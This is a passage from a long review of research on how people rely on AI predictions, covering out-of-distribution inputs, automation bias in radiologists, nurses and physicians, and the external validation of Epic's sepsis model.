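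People who used interactive explanations nonetheless found the AI's assistance more useful in both defendant tasks. They also gave different reasons for their own decisions. In ICPSR, they mentioned age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions were among the three attributes most closely related to the outcome. In COMPAS, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases, but they describe this part of the study as exploratory. An organisation that asked its staff whether such a feature was useful would learn little about whether it helped them catch errors.

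People working with the AI did not significantly outperform the model alone in any group. On cases like the training data, they did significantly worse than the model in every group and every task. The gap was smaller for young defendants. In ICPSR, people's accuracy was significantly lower for these defendants in five of the six groups, but the model's accuracy fell further, which narrowed the gap.

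### More reliance on unfamiliar cases

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models under Covariate Shift*, found that people relied on the model more when cases were out of distribution, even though it performed worse on them. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for defendants. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call Chiang and Yin's result surprising. Two of them had also worked on the experiments with defendants.

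Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Agreement counts every case in which a person and a model give the same answer, including cases where the person would have given that answer anyway. Reliance, in the strict sense, means that the model's answer influenced the person's. Agreement can therefore fall on unfamiliar cases while reliance rises, if people's own judgements differ more from the model's on those cases but they defer to the model more often.

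People might rely on a model more on unfamiliar cases because they are less sure of their own answers. Suppose a user believes that a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. On a familiar case she is 85% sure of her own answer, so she keeps it. On an unfamiliar one she is only 60% sure, so she follows the model. If she has judged her own accuracy correctly but the model is right on only 55% of unfamiliar cases, she would have done better alone. Her choice was reasonable given what she believed, but she didn't realize that the model was also less accurate on unfamiliar cases.

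There is some evidence that people rely on algorithms when problems are hard. Bogert (2021) studied this in a University of Georgia dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*. Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes research at the same university in which people trusted an algorithm's answer more as the problem became more complex.

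Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though. Young defendants were harder for people to judge than older ones, yet people agreed with the model less about them. Agreement may depend on how difficult a case feels. People predicting whether a stranger will miss a court date may feel as unsure about a 22-year-old as about a 42-year-old, whereas a two-line biography seems to give them too little information.

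Liu and colleagues describe the people in Chiang and Yin's study as aware of the distribution shift, which makes their greater reliance on the model harder to explain. But knowing that the data are unfamiliar should reduce a person's trust in a model only if she also knows that models tend to be less accurate on such data. That may not be obvious to someone who thinks a computer applies the same rules to everything.

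Liu and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question, because the young defendants were new to the model and also a different kind of case for the people judging them. A better test would give everyone the same cases but randomly assign each person one of two models, only one of them trained on similar cases. Any difference in reliance between the two groups would come from the models and what people could tell about them.

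### Adjusting a prediction

Users of AI forecasts often adjust a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a program predicts a shop's daily sales. It predicts 10 too few on ordinary days and 50 too few on public holidays, which its training data did not include. The manager should add 10 on ordinary days and 50 on holidays. If she has seen as many holidays as ordinary days and adds 30 every time, her average adjustment is correct, but each adjusted forecast is off by 20.

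DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, in *Warnings and Endorsements*, expected people to make this mistake, which they call naive adjusting. In an online experiment, some participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions for a mixture of typical and outlying inputs, while others saw only typical inputs or only outlying ones. People who saw the mixture deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more than the other groups. Since people who saw only outliers did better, the difficulty was in telling the two kinds of input apart, or in changing the adjustment to suit each, rather than in the outliers themselves.

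In a second experiment, the researchers tested two labels, a warning shown to participants when an input's values made it an outlier and an endorsement shown when the values were typical. Warnings reduced the average deviation by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%.

If the 2.4 to 2.8 ratio from the first experiment also applies to the second, the two labels together removed roughly four-fifths of the extra error from mixing the two kinds of input. This comparison between experiments is rough, but it suggests that most of the problem was a lack of information. People who were told which inputs were unusual largely adjusted, as the theory of reasonable inattention predicts.

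People did better with both warnings and endorsements than with warnings alone. It is less obvious why endorsements helped, because if every unusual input carries a warning, a careful user can already infer that an input without one is typical. Perhaps people did not make this inference, or perhaps the endorsement reminded them to adjust less. In either case, a program that only flags unusual inputs may help users less than one that also endorses typical inputs.

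Any such label needs a cut-off, and an input just beyond it may be no harder for the model than one just inside. The third experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* therefore used "fringeliers", inputs with values slightly outside the range of the training data. Both kinds of label remained useful with these inputs.

These labels work only if the program checks the data containing the unusual values. A program that received the infant's chest X-ray without her age would need an out-of-distribution detector instead. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports an online study in which potential users of health applications saw the kind of score that such a detector produces. They found predictions with low scores less trustworthy and were less willing to base medical decisions on them. These responses do not show that the scores improve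 people's decisions.

In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), four types of information about a machine learning system all increased people's trust in its recommendations, so more information does not always make people more cautious.

### Learning a model's limits from experience

Most users get no labels and have to learn from experience where a model fails. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn a model's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiments, people worked better with a model whose errors followed a simple, consistent rule than with one whose errors followed a complicated rule or occurred only some of the time.

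Users can also learn which inputs a system gets wrong, and an update can then change which ones those are. Suppose a chest X-ray program misreads 10 of every 100 images, all taken on a portable scanner. A doctor who has learned this reads those 10 herself, correctly, so all 100 patients get the right result. An update then cuts the errors to five, but all five are on images from the ordinary scanner. If the doctor still reads only the portable scanner's images herself, five patients get a wrong result even though the program has improved.

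Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right, which is 85 out of 90, or 94%, in this example. They found that an update that makes the model more accurate can still make the person and the model perform worse together, because the new model makes errors where the user has learned to trust it. The inputs themselves have not changed, but the model can now fail on them without the user noticing.

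Users need feedback to learn a model's error boundary, and they often get little. A college that rejects an applicant never finds out how she would have done there. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, investigated how people decide whether to rely on a model when they don't know how often it is right.

Lu and Yin also recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, and asked them to predict whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Each participant made a prediction, saw the model's and then gave a final answer. In a pilot study with 315 people, Lu and Yin had identified cases on which people felt very confident, including some that most people got wrong. They took the first 20 cases in the main experiment from this set, and arranged for the model's predictions to match the majority's view on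 40%, 70% or 100% of them. They then used ten further cases to measure how willing participants were to follow the model's recommendations.

Participants received no information about the model's accuracy, and their reliance on it depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them. In effect, they judged its accuracy by comparing its answers with their own confident judgements. This works when those judgements are right, but it leads people to rely too much on a model that shares their mistakes and too little on one that could correct them.

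Users could also come to trust a program more when they share its mistake on an out-of-scope input. For example, a program for adults might label a newborn's normal heart as enlarged because it would count as enlarged in an adult. A doctor who rarely sees newborns may confidently make the same mistake, and she would then trust the program more because it agreed with her.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then based their reliance on that figure, and their level of agreement with the model no longer had much effect. But on an out-of-scope input, a user's confident disagreement with the model may be her only sign that something is wrong, and a high average accuracy could lead her to ignore it.

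A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed and when they disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance if people had mostly agreed with the model on cases they were sure about, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about.

Even a statistician who has the right answers may not be able to predict how well people and models will complement each other on new inputs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI predictions using fixed weights fitted to data on some topics, then tested the combination on a topic left out. On questions about prices, the combination made smaller errors when that topic had been left out, perhaps because it then had more data to learn from. In other cases, the loss of accuracy coincided with a large change in how human and AI predictions were related.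 A user's experience of when to trust a model on one topic could therefore mislead her on the next.

Lai and colleagues asked people to find a model's limits before anyone relied on it. They gave 240 Mechanical Turk workers a model that detects abusive comments and asked them to choose keywords that marked the comments on which its decisions could be trusted. Participants could search real comments and see how the model handled them. Their rules raised precision, the share of comments flagged as abusive that really are abusive. When the model had been trained on similar comments, combining it with these rules worked better than either the model alone or the keyword rules that moderators write by hand. When it had been trained on different data, the combination still did better than the model alone, but worse than the hand-written rules. Participants could find some of the inputs that this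 model handled well, but not enough to make up for its weakness.

### Generalising from a language model's answers

Users of language models have to guess at competence across a far wider range of tasks. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, so it is natural to infer the same about a model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan called this process the human generalisation function. Its input is one question and whether the model answered it correctly, and its output is how likely a person then thinks the model is to answer another question correctly.

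Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples, covering 79 tasks, of people inferring from a model's answers how it would do on other questions. They found that people generalise in consistent ways, but that models don't always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it. Frequent failures discourage people from using a weak model, while a strong one can make them confident about questions it can't answer. The more capable model might still be more accurate over all possible questions, but people use it on only some of them.

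People also judge a model by the way it writes. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes a study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, which found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The study also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate, while wording that expressed low confidence made them less confident. Such wording would help with an out-of-scope question only if the model's confidence were lower on that question, which is not guaranteed.

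People do notice some signs that an explanation is unreliable. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people answer factual questions with ChatGPT's help and found that they treated contradictions within an explanation as one such sign. They also looked up sources to check details, and relied less on wrong answers when the sources were helpful. The bank customer in the earlier example could check her fee on the bank's website, but if the chatbot gives her a single wrong figure in a clear, consistent sentence, there is no contradiction to prompt her to check.

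### What online participants and artificial tasks can show

In these experiments, researchers know the right answers, can choose the model's training data and can randomly assign people to work with or without its predictions, all of which are hard to arrange in a workplace. Liu and colleagues could therefore show that seeing wrong predictions led people to repeat them. In a hospital that had bought an AI program, a doctor and the program might instead make the same mistake because the case was hard for both.

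The frequency of unusual inputs in Liu and colleagues' test is less realistic, since half of the cases were out of distribution. If 2% of real cases are out of distribution, most batches of 20 will contain none. The median participant also finished in under ten minutes, too little time for much complacency to develop. For both reasons, people at work may be worse at noticing out-of-scope inputs than these participants were.

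Other differences suggest that people at work could do better. Participants saw only seven attributes of each defendant, which weren't enough to predict with certainty what the defendant would do next. A doctor looking at an infant's X-ray can see that it shows an infant and may know how an infant's chest differs from an adult's. She is also responsible for a patient, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants earned about $11 an hour regardless of what happened to the defendants. However, she may be busier than they were.

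Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers are also poor substitutes for judges, but point out that judges find these predictions difficult too. Researchers still have to give wrong predictions to professionals to test whether professional training helps people catch them.

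## Experiments on professionals given wrong AI advice

Experience helps professionals catch wrong AI advice, but even very experienced ones accept a lot of it. The clearest evidence comes from radiology, where researchers show doctors an image with a wrong answer, supposedly from an AI system, and measure how often the doctors adopt it.

### Experience and wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

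The table shows the share of mammograms each group categorized correctly. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they were still wrong on more than half of those mammograms. Anyone who accepted all 40 suggestions without looking at the images would have scored 70%, better than two of the three groups and about the same as the third.

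All three groups also rejected about one right suggestion in five, so the radiologists were not simply copying the AI. A wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step from the right one and doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The experiment can't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own, because it compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no readings without AI.

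In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. On some scans the AI marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, the last result may be partly due to chance, but it fits the pattern in mammography.

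*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation with trainee radiologists. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' diagnostic accuracy on breast cancers, but accuracy stayed about the same among trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers even when the AI was right, so part of their difficulty was a lack of skill. By contrast, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience, though a pilot could easily miss a moderate difference.

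Together, these experiments indicate that experts are better protected from automation complacency than amateurs, though not reliably. This counts against the claim by Janhonen and colleagues that they are no better protected.

Researchers have also measured where radiologists look. According to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's attention-based explanation of automation bias. Radiologists can't use their experience to interpret part of an image they have hardly looked at.

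Experienced radiologists probably resist wrong suggestions because they can form their own opinion of the image. If so, they may be least able to resist them when the input is out of scope. A radiologist who has read adult chest X-rays for 20 years may have seen very few infant X-rays, so she would have little experience for judging the program's answer. None of these experiments tested this, because they used kinds of images that participants were supposed to be able to read.

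### Errors that nobody planted

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model that had performed well in laboratory tests but did badly on images from a hospital in Australia. Across 21 examinations of hands and arms, it correctly judged whether there was an abnormality only 12 times. Researchers didn't invent these mistakes, so they are much closer to a real failure outside the intended context than planted errors are.

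The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays and in some countries also interpret them. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the model, and finally with the model's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

| Group | Model's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after seeing the diagnosis |
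|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Both groups did better alone on the examinations that the model got wrong than on the ones it got right. The people and the model therefore had different weaknesses, so a person who could tell when the model was right could have gained a lot from its advice. The qualified radiographers seem to have been better at this than the students. Their accuracy rose by 30% of the maximum possible increase when the model was right, and fell by only 6% of the maximum possible decrease when it was wrong. For students the figures were 23% and 16%. This suggests that experience made people more selective about the advice, and not just more resistant to it.

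The comparison is rough because it uses net changes and includes only 39 final decisions by qualified radiographers about examinations that the model got wrong. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, although students changed their minds significantly more often. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone, which helps explain why accuracy was so low throughout.

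The model's confidence was of little help to participants. The model was 99.3% confident in one wrong diagnosis and 83.6% confident in a right one. The heatmaps may even have done harm, since accuracy on examinations with an abnormality fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw them.

Participants' average trust in the AI did fall, however, even though nobody had told them the right answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, it dropped from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Some participants left before the final rating, which may have affected the averages, but trust had already fallen by the time participants rated individual examinations. They seem to have recognised that the AI was worse than they had expected, without always being able to tell which of its diagnoses to reject.

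In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on a task outside an AI system's competence. They gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was likely to get it wrong. The problem came with a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything that mattered, but notes from interviews pointed to a different conclusion. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. On other tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it did better than those who did not.

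This result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because much more capable models have replaced GPT-4. But users may still have the consultants' difficulty in recognizing which tasks an AI will fail. The consultants were working in their own profession, and nothing on the screen distinguished the task that GPT-4 would fail from those it did well.

Later research also suggests that a better model does not automatically improve its users' performance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which members of the public used language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them did worse than the models and no better than people who relied on their usual resources.

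### Nurses and physicians

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), by Morey, Rayo and Woods, describes the largest of these experiments in health care, which they had published in *npj Digital Medicine* a month earlier. In this intensive care experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

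The researchers scored performance higher when participants were more concerned about patients who turned out to be emergencies and less concerned about the others. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as the difference between two ratings. Suppose a nurse working alone rates her concern at 8 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a difference of 5. If misleading predictions bring both averages to 5.5, the difference drops to 0, a fall of 100%. If she then becomes slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger, the difference becomes negative and the fall exceeds 100%. Morey and colleagues report that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse,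 when the predictions were misleading.

The two ranges show that nurses got some cases wrong after seeing the algorithm's prediction, even though they found those cases easy without it. The algorithm performed poorly on these cases. The ranges describe the extremes, so they don't show that AI did more harm than good on average. Morey and colleagues conclude from further analysis that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and they do not attribute this to laziness or a decision to defer to the AI. Annotating the predictions made no significant difference.

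The experiment provides little evidence about whether expertise protects nurses, because 97% of the participants were students. But Morey and colleagues state more generally that years of experience and familiarity with AI tools do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether wrong AI advice misleads physicians even when they have been trained in AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those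 exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Patel, who writes the medical newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports that the physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, while those with flawed ones scored about 14 percentage points lower. The group with flawed suggestions also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice 18.3 points less often. If both groups consulted ChatGPT equally often, and the errors could affect only physicians who consulted it, the average loss among those physicians was about 20 points.

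Patel treats this as the effect of using AI, but both groups had access to it. The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so it can't show whether the physicians who received flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice. It also had no group without the training, so the course may have helped somewhat, but not enough.

### When experts reject correct advice

Professionals sometimes trust AI too much, but they also reject good advice, so an organisation can't solve the problem simply by telling them to trust it less. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI system. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

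The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own view and harmed those who were confident.

Automation neglect alone can't explain the harm, since giving useful information too little weight is still better than giving it none. The researchers found that radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a disease, and that the radiologist's reading and the program's prediction would each alone raise the probability for one patient to 80%. If the two are independent, together they raise it to 94%. If both are based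 on the same pale patch on the same X-ray, the program adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. The same mistake could happen with an out-of-scope input. A doctor unfamiliar with infants might suspect disease on seeing the girl's thymus, then feel sure when the program marked the same patch.

An experiment with a language model gave a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work on written cases with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Some may have rejected good suggestions,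 and others may not have asked the right questions.

A single way of using AI can explain why radiologists follow wrong suggestions in one experiment and give AI too little weight in another. Suppose a radiologist and a program disagree about 100 images, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the program is right about 80 of them. She can't tell which 80, so she follows the program 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 48 of the 80 right and 8 of the other 20, or 56 in total. She would have scored 80 by always following the program, so on average she trusts it too little. But a researcher who looked only at the 20 images the program got wrong would find that she gave up a correct answer on 12 of them, and would call this automation bias.

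Telling the professional to be more sceptical of every answer would lower her total further. Knowing which inputs are out of scope would help her decide which answers to doubt.

### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people work out for themselves that an AI assistant is unreliable, although its participants were psychology students rather than professionals.

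In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some students got this advice in a text conversation with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence.

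Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In that group, 67% of those whose assistant had been right so far gave up their correct answer on the fifth question, compared with 21% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a significant difference. Four wrong answers in a row had not made these students noticeably more careful, because they did not know the answers were wrong.

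In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they adopted its final answer about as often (89% of the time against 90%). Like the radiographers, they had some sense that the assistant was unreliable but could not tell when to reject its advice.

Knowledge of the subject did help. For the first question they discussed, the researchers had chosen questions the students felt very confident about. The assistant had no track record yet, and students who disagreed with it adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% of the time if it was false. On the questions they felt least confident about, students accepted false answers as readily as true ones. This fits the radiology results, where the people who knew most about the images were the hardest to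 mislead.

The assistants in these experiments were set up to persuade, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used in the first experiment, is good at it. A bank's chatbot that gives a wrong fee isn't deliberately arguing for it. In the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 42% of students on the last question after a conversation, but 17% when it stated its answer in one line. But professionals may get even less feedback than the students did. A radiologist who accepts a wrong answer may not find out for months, if ever.

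Organisations increasingly provide such assistants to customers, patients and employees. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on "organisation-backed AI advisers", which are systems that users reasonably assume speak for the organisation. They separate reliance from two things that researchers often confuse with it: scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification, which is checking it.

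The bank's customer who acts on the wrong fee may never have doubted the figure, may have doubted it but not had time to check, or may have checked it against an out-of-date page on the bank's website. All three count as reliance, but each calls for a different remedy. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study measured reliance and few measured scepticism. Studies of these advisers in real use were rare. None of the studies they reviewed varied the subject of the answers to see whether people are more careful with subjects on which AI is more likely to be wrong.

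### What planted errors can and cannot measure

Most experiments on professionals have the same gap, because researchers attach a wrong answer to an ordinary case. A radiologist who rejects the answer has noticed that it doesn't fit the image, but she hasn't had to judge whether the program was meant to read that kind of image. An estimate of how often professionals miss out-of-scope failures has to account for the differences between these two tasks.

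The most obvious difference between the experiment and ordinary work is how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and few hospitals would keep a program with that error rate. By the signal detection formula given earlier, the evidence a user needs before intervening is proportional to (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the error rate. That ratio is 2.3 when *p* is 30% and 49 when it is 2%. A radiologist who knew the error rate should therefore require 21 times as much evidence to overrule a program that is wrong 2% of the time as to overrule one that is wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists in the experiment did not know the rate and may not have worked it out, but any suspicion they developed would have made them more careful than they would be at work.

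The mix of cases can also change how people read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image abnormal when they see more cancers than usual. Experiments often include many more cancers than ordinary screening does, because otherwise participants would need to read thousands of images. The extra cancers probably make radiologists more inclined to suspect disease, and so less likely to accept a false all-clear from the AI.

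Both differences suggest that planted-error experiments underestimate how often professionals would accept a given wrong answer in practice. Other differences suggest that the experiments overestimate it. No patient will suffer if a participant is careless, and participants often lack the medical history that would make them doubt a suggestion. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment, radiologists made better diagnoses when they had that history. In practice, a doctor may also notice that an input is out of scope, for example because the patient is an infant. When the AI's reading of an adult's mammogram contains a planted error, she can notice only the error.

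How well the experiments reflect the real risk therefore depends largely on how easily a doctor can see that an input is outside the program's intended context. For inputs that look ordinary, such as an adult's image from an unfamiliar scanner, the experiments probably underestimate the risk. The doctor gets no extra clue and, after months of mostly correct answers, is likely to be less watchful than a participant in an experiment. For conspicuous inputs such as the infant's X-ray, the experiments could overestimate or underestimate the risk, because it isn't clear how many doctors who notice the patient's age would also think of the program's limits.

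However, the experiments overestimate the total harm from wrong advice because they include so much of it. If the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had received wrong suggestions for 2% of the mammograms and responded in the same way, they would have categorised 78.5% of all mammograms correctly, only about one percentage point less than with perfect suggestions. In practice, AI support can do good overall. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. AI support can have this overall benefit and still fail seriously for a small group of patients.

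A direct test of whether professionals recognise out-of-scope inputs would need a real program and inputs from both inside and outside its intended context, with right and wrong answers in each group. Researchers could ask each doctor whether the program was suitable for the patient before showing her its answer, then see whether she checked out-of-scope answers more carefully even when they were right. If she was more careful only when the answer was wrong, she would be reacting to the answer rather than to the patient being out of scope. The radiography and consulting experiments came closest to such a test because their AI failed on material it could not handle, but neither was designed to test whether participants knew this before they saw its answers.

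## Measurements and surveys of AI in use

At work, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows which of an AI system's answers are wrong until someone checks them against what later turned out to be true, and years can pass before anyone does.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

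Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, based on three sites. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients and found 0.63, a result that *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites as an example of how a model can seem successful until someone tests it on a different population. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside tests, so the model performed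 about as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals and no better than chance at others.

Doctors could hardly have discovered this from the alerts. In a later comparison at four health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients this first version flagged had sepsis. Doctors would have seen about six false alarms for every correct one at the best site and about thirteen at the worst. Nobody can tell these rates apart without keeping count, and the model produced no alerts for the patients it missed.

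People noticed much faster when the sepsis model raised too many alerts. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed the patient population and the model was producing spurious alerts. The relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had also changed, so this was concept drift as well as a change in the inputs. The committee responsible for the hospital's clinical AI made the decision within weeks of the first wave. By contrast, Michigan's test of the model's accuracy in ordinary times was published about three years after the model's release.

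In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were similar or better. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

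| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | Score at which it catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The same score means different things in different hospitals. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of the cases at Emory, but at Michigan the threshold has to be as low as 14 to catch the same share. Staff who moved from one hospital to the other would see nothing on the screen that shows this difference.

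Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Counting them as missed cases lowers the share of cases the model caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

An AUROC for a whole hospital stay also doesn't measure how well the model predicts that a patient is about to develop sepsis, which is what a doctor needs to know. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and looked four hours ahead, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts, but most of the alerts will still be false. It is reasonable for a doctor to learn to dismiss them, but she may then dismiss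 a correct one too.

Hospital records have a less obvious weakness as a standard for checking a model's answers. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of failing organs. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would have had neither the culture nor the antibiotics, and would be counted as not having sepsis. The records therefore cannot be used to identify cases that both the model and the doctors missed, which matter most for judging human oversight.

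Alerts can also change the records. At these hospitals, the second version sent alerts to staff, while the first ran silently. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert more likely to count as correct. This would make the second version seem more accurate than it was. The effect was probably small, since the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the second version, but past records alone aren't enough to rule it out.

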